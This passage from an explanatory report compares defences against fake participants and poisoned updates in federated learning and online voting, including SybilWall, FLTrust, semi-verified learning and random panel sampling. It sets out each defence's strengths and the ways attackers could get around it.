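SybilWall, described in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023), also uses a network of participants, but it does not assume that links to honest participants are scarce. It allows for an attacker who can choose which honest participants to connect to. Each participant trains a model and combines it with its neighbours' models, using a version of FoolsGold to give less weight to those that are too similar. An attacker could avoid this by placing only one Sybil next to each honest participant, so SybilWall also passes on signed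 records of more distant participants' models. These records may expose similar models from Sybils on opposite sides of the network.

In tests of SybilWall with 99 honest participants, adding Sybils generally made the attack less successful, because the Sybils resembled one another and so were easier to detect. They used real images with swapped labels or an added backdoor pattern. SybilWall was among the best methods in every comparison, but backdoors still became more effective as training continued, and it cannot stop a lone attacker. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to train each Sybil's model separately. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that an attacker who could do this, or who added noise to unimportant parameters, might make the Sybils different enough to avoid detection.

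### FLTrust

A server with a small clean dataset can use it to judge updates, even if most of them are fake. In FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and co-authors introduced in 2021, the server trains on its own data in each round to produce a reference update, *g*₀. It gives each participant's update *g*ᵢ a trust score:

*t*ᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of *g*ᵢ and *g*₀)

An update that points the same way as the reference scores 1, and one that points sideways or backwards scores 0. The server then rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, using the scores as weights. Reversed updates have no effect, however many there are, because they all get zero weight. Rescaling stops a fake update from gaining influence by being very long.

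In tests by FLTrust's designers, a clean dataset of fewer than 100 examples was enough to train accurate models when 40% to 60% of participants were malicious. The attacks included updates optimised against FLTrust itself. Jia and colleagues compared FLTrust with their own reputation system on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a fifth of participants reversing their updates. The two were effectively tied, with accuracies of 73.1% for FLTrust and 72.6% for the reputation system. The reputation system also depended on trusted data, using 5,000 public test images.

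The score measures only how closely an update matches the reference direction, so an attacker can exploit movement in other directions. Suppose ten honest updates and ten fakes all have a similarity of 0.4 to the reference, so they get equal weight. After rescaling to length 1, each update moves 0.4 in the reference direction and about 0.92 sideways. If the honest updates go sideways in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out. If the fakes all go sideways in the same direction, they push the average 0.46 sideways, further than it moves forwards. With 30 fakes, the sideways push rises to 0.69. FLTrust can therefore tolerate a dishonest majority whose updates clearly conflict with the clean data, but the number of fakes still matters if they can get good scores. PoisonedFL, a later attack that needs only the global model, also defeated FLTrust in its designers' tests.

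The defence also depends on how well the clean data represent the task. If the server's records all come from adults, updates from a children's hospital may score badly. Tertulino and colleagues point out that a medical server would need representative patient data, the kind of data the federation was meant to avoid collecting.

### Semi-verified learning

FLTrust uses its clean data to score every contribution. Semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues studied alongside list-decodable learning, can use a few checked examples to choose between explanations of the untrusted data, even when those examples alone are not nearly enough to learn from.

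In the earlier case, five rival groups of 20 contributions each were centred on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the server verifies one example with a value of 1.04, it can choose the group around 1 and use all 20 members to get a more accurate answer.

Real examples are noisier, so the server needs more of them. Suppose it has five candidate models for predicting deaths in hospital, and the right one's accuracy is at least 30 percentage points higher than any other's. By a standard bound, about 100 checked records are enough to pick the right model with 95% confidence. With 100 candidates, about 170 are enough. Sending more fakes increases the number of records needed only if it adds candidates.

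The server must still be able to find the honest group. If honest contributions vary too much to form a group, the right answer may not be among the candidates. The checked examples must also come from the same population as the honest contributions. They should stay secret, because an attacker who knows which 100 patients the server will use can build a model that does well on those patients and badly on everyone else.

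### Random sampling

An open vote lets the attacker choose where to use its fake accounts. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members, 100 of them fake, and invites anyone to judge a disputed post. If five honest members respond, six fakes are enough to win. If the platform instead picks 11 members at random, the chance that at least six are fake is less than one in two billion.

The protection depends on the share of fakes in the pool and the size of the panel. The table gives the chance that fakes make up a majority of a random panel.

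| Fakes in the pool | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | Negligible |
| 20% | 1.2% | Negligible |
| 30% | 7.8% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 25% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

A larger panel is less likely to have a fake majority when fakes are a minority of the pool, but more likely to have one when they are a majority of the pool. Even a small risk per panel adds up over many panels, as it does over many rounds of federated training, although the attacker cannot choose which panels it wins. Fakes can also win without a majority on questions that honest members often get wrong.

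Very small panels give weak protection. If a fifth of the pool is dishonest, about one in ten panels of three has a dishonest majority. A reputation system like Jia and colleagues' can tolerate some of these panels because it combines results from many rounds, but a system that makes a final decision after one vote cannot.

The calculation assumes that everyone who is asked replies. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 members are fake and always reply, while only a tenth of the 9,000 honest members do. The fakes are 10% of the pool but 53% of the replies. An organiser can reduce this problem by paying people for their time or by treating a low response rate as a reason not to decide. Replacing everyone who doesn't reply with another random member would not solve it, because fake members would also be more likely to reply among the replacements.

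Sampling also usually leaves out the people who know most about a subject. If 20 of the 10,000 members understand a technical question, a panel of 11 has about a 98% chance of including none of them. Everyone must also trust whoever keeps the membership list and runs the draw, since an attacker who can predict or repeat the draw can wait for a favourable panel. The open web has no list of honest authors to draw from. A search engine could sample from approved publishers, but it would then depend on whoever approved them.

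### Combining the methods

Random sampling and personhood credentials work well together. Credentials make it expensive to fill the pool with fakes, and sampling stops an attacker from concentrating rented credentials on one decision. If all 10,000 members have credentials and an attacker rents 1,000 of them at $25 each, the attacker spends $25,000 for about a 1 in 3,400 chance of a majority on a given panel of 11, assuming everyone on the panel replies. In the open vote, renting six credentials would cost $150. X's sampling check for Community Notes similarly raises the number of accounts an attacker needs.

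Neither of these methods checks what people submit. A robust rule such as the median can limit the harm from a minority of bad contributors who get through, as it did among those who passed the hospital credential check. Trusted data can add protection if that minority grows into a majority, but only where the contributions are related to the checked examples. A few verified hospital records can be used to test a model that predicts deaths, but not to decide which hotel is pleasant.

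Combining defences helps less when they share a weakness. A deposit and a proof-of-work puzzle both make an attack more expensive, so a rich attacker can pay for both. Reputation adds a delay, which deters an attacker who needs a result tomorrow but not one who can spend a year preparing accounts.

Reputation and random sampling can work against each other. In a test by Jia and colleagues where a fifth of participants were unreliable, 71.8% of training rounds succeeded when the system picked participants at random, 83.1% when it chose them by their hardware, and 91.9% when it also considered reputation. Selecting for reputation improves results against participants who are consistently unreliable. But a patient attacker can get selected by building a good record, which wouldn't improve its chances in a random draw. A system could compromise by excluding participants with poor records and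 drawing at random from the rest, so that a long good record qualifies a participant for the draw but doesn't raise its chance of being picked.

Even with all these controls, honest panel members may have relied on the same AI-generated article. The organiser can ask them for their sources, or give them different original documents to examine, before treating their agreement as independent evidence.
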